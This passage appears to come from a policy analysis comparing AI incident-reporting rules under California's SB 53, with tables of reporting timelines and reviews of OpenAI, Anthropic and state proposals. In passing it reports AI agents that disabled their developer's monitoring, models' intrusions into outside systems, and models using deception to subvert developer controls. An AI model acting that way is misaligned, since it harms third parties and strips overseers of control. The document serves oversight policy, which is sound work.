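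The 30-day limit in the tiered rule follows the Australian and nuclear rules that make long investigations reportable. In the table, day 1 is 1 February, so the quarter ends on day 59 and the quarterly report is due on day 74. The developer sends each report one day before its deadline and each update on the day it learns the news.

| Breach and rule | Day 3 | Day 15 | Day 40 | Day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
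| **Missed evaluation** | | | | |
| Suspicion | No test results exist for the released version | Nobody ran the tests; lawyers disagree on an exemption | Breach confirmed; late tests are reassuring | No change |
| Confirmed finding | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Breach confirmed; late tests are reassuring |
| Quarterly | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Full account |
| Tiered | Nothing, unless it inspects the log | Nothing, unless it inspects the log | Breach confirmed; late tests are reassuring | Full account |
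| **Lapsed control** | | | | |
| Suspicion | Approval step was off for 21 days; engineers have restored it | Six days of logs are missing; the rest show no unexplained copying | Outside firm finds no theft but can't rule it out | No change |
| Confirmed finding | Nothing | Approval step was off for 21 days; six days of logs are missing | No change | No change |
| Quarterly | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Full account |
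| Tiered | Same as under suspicion | Same as under suspicion | Same as under suspicion | Full account |
| **Crossed threshold** | | | | |
| Suspicion | Model solved 11 of 20 challenges and is on sale without safeguards | Model solved 52 of 100 and is still on sale | Model was over the line at release; safeguards are now in place | No change |
| Confirmed finding | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Model was over the line at release; safeguards are now in place |
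| Quarterly | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Full account |
| Tiered | Same as under suspicion | Same as under suspicion | Same as under suspicion | Full account |

The confirmed-finding rule does surprisingly badly. Under this rule, the developer reports both the missed evaluation and the crossed threshold on day 54, only 19 days before the quarterly report. In the crossed-threshold case, the regulator learns of the danger two weeks after the developer has removed it. The rule works better for the lapsed control because the developer knows on day 1 that it broke its promise. But if the law required a report only after a confirmed theft, the developer would never have to report the lapse.

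Under the quarterly rule, how long the regulator waits for a report depends heavily on when in the quarter an employee notices the breach. The report would be due 15 days later if she noticed it on the last day, but about three and a half months later if she noticed it on the first.

The suspicion rule gives the regulator the most information in every row, but all three of these suspicions turned out to be right. Suppose twelve developers each had 40 suspected breaches a year, most of them false or trivial, and one in ten met the tiered rule's test for urgent notice. The suspicion rule would produce 480 urgent notices a year and the tiered rule 48. If each notice took two working days to handle, the suspicion rule would require more than four full-time analysts, and the tiered rule less than half of one analyst's time. Logged cases still unresolved after 30 days would add to the tiered rule's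 workload, but they would be less urgent.

The tiered rule depends on developers putting cases in the right tier. A developer embarrassed by the lapsed control could log it as a brief outage of an approval tool, and the regulator might not notice for months. Lawmakers could make this harder by listing failures that always need urgent notice, such as any loss of a promised control over model weights. The dated log would also help an inspector show what the developer knew and when, unless the developer left the case out.

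The missed evaluation could reasonably go in either tier. The table puts it in the log because nobody has evidence that the model is dangerous. A stricter drafter could require urgent notice whenever a developer releases a model without its promised biological-weapons tests. That would add few reports, because developers don't release many models.

### What reforms have people proposed?

Proposals for reporting AI incidents disagree about the deadline, and even more about what developers should report. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues recommended a system for reporting adverse events. According to Mondaq's *California Releases Comprehensive Report For AI Governance*, reporting would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. Users could report problems that a developer had missed, but they can't see whether a developer skipped an internal test. Mondaq notes that the report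 by Bommasani and colleagues set out themes for lawmakers rather than a specific framework, so it left open whether developers should report on suspicion or on a schedule.

Researchers have also tried to widen what developers would report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents. It offers this only as a working definition and notes that experts had not agreed on one by July 2025. Kolt and colleagues' proposal is the only one here that would clearly make the missed evaluation reportable in its own right, because it covers safety procedures that nobody adopted.

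In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) want government to receive enough information on serious incidents. They see the law as a way to gather evidence before deciding on stricter rules, and they count the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages risk for years. If the law is meant to gather evidence, the state has good reason to collect minor cases too, at least in a log, because it can't yet know which ones will matter. Two of the report's writers have since joined organisations with a direct interest in the answer. One works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and the other works at Anthropic.

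#### What the companies want

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. According to a statement quoted by Engadget, OpenAI wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, which it defines as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The word "could" makes this definition broader than most of SB 53's categories, since nobody has to be hurt.

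OpenAI's definition would cover the Hugging Face attack and probably Anthropic's intrusions. It might not cover the German wiki, unless the disused site held something confidential. It wouldn't cover agents that disabled OpenAI's own monitoring, because no third party was involved. OpenAI asks for stronger internal security to prevent such cases, but that isn't the same as reporting them. The statement sets no deadline for reports, and a duty to monitor doesn't by itself require a developer to tell the state what it finds.

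In September, OpenAI called for national rules that include incident reporting. AI Central's commentary *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* objects that reports and audits don't address the engineering failures behind the Hugging Face attack, such as the weak test environment. Reports can't fix those failures, but a regulator that required developers to explain an incident's cause could warn others about the same weakness, as nuclear regulators do.

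Anthropic has apparently proposed a slower deadline. According to gentic.news' *Anthropic's 19-Page AI Framework Skips Runtime Safety, Mandates 15-Day Reports*, the company's proposed framework for governments would give developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, including one in which a model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls. The article is weak evidence because it is AI-generated and draws on a Reddit post. If it is accurate, Anthropic proposed much the same deadline as SB 53's shortly before discovering its own models' intrusions.

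#### California's 48-hour proposal

California's latest plan would require the fastest reporting. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how developers could report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The state published its recommendations on 18 November. The official announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), promises expanded incident reporting and a power to order emergency shutdowns but gives no deadline for reports. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, a commentary that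 supports the plan, says they would have to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone.

The wider definition would fix the problem that kept the Hugging Face attack outside SB 53. The shutdown power would make early notice more valuable, since the state could act on it. But the shorter deadline may achieve less than it seems to, because neither Jefferson Public Radio nor Wiblin mentions a change to when the period starts.

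The earlier example of the falsified log shows why the reporting threshold matters. An engineer finds the log on day 1, the team has grounds to reasonably believe a breach occurred by day 5, and a formal review ends on day 30.

| When the period starts | Report due under a 15-day deadline | Report due under a 48-hour deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The formal review ends | Day 45 | Day 32 |
| The team has grounds for reasonable belief | Day 20 | Day 7 |

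California would get reports 13 days sooner by cutting its 15-day deadline to 48 hours, but 25 days sooner by keeping the 15-day deadline and starting it when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. It could do both. The deadline shouldn't run from the incident itself, which is how a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 described it, because a 48-hour deadline would have expired months before Anthropic found its January intrusion.

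None of the three sample breaches is a loss of control, so the 48-hour rule wouldn't apply to them. The state could still hear of them from independent evaluators. Wiblin says the plan would give state-licensed evaluators continuing access to each large developer and let the state see their findings unredacted. Developers would have to prove they were following the rules. An evaluator might notice the missed tests well before a yearly auditor, but how soon the state learned of them would depend on when the evaluator had to report.

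The plan also tries to make evaluators more independent. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, Jefferson Public Radio reports. The state may therefore assign evaluators to companies instead of letting companies hire them. The plan would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, so the contractors on Anthropic's platforms could report a missing safeguard with less fear of retaliation.

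Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, welcomed the plan's progress on independent evaluation. Jefferson Public Radio does not quote him on the 48-hour deadline. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with the legislature on "full incident reporting" and shutdown powers.

Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December. Wiblin warns that a law passed in 2027 wouldn't normally take effect until January 2028, a year after the 72-hour rules in New York and Illinois take effect. An urgency measure would take effect as soon as the governor signed it, but it needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. A special session could pass a law by simple majority, which would take effect about three months after the session ended.
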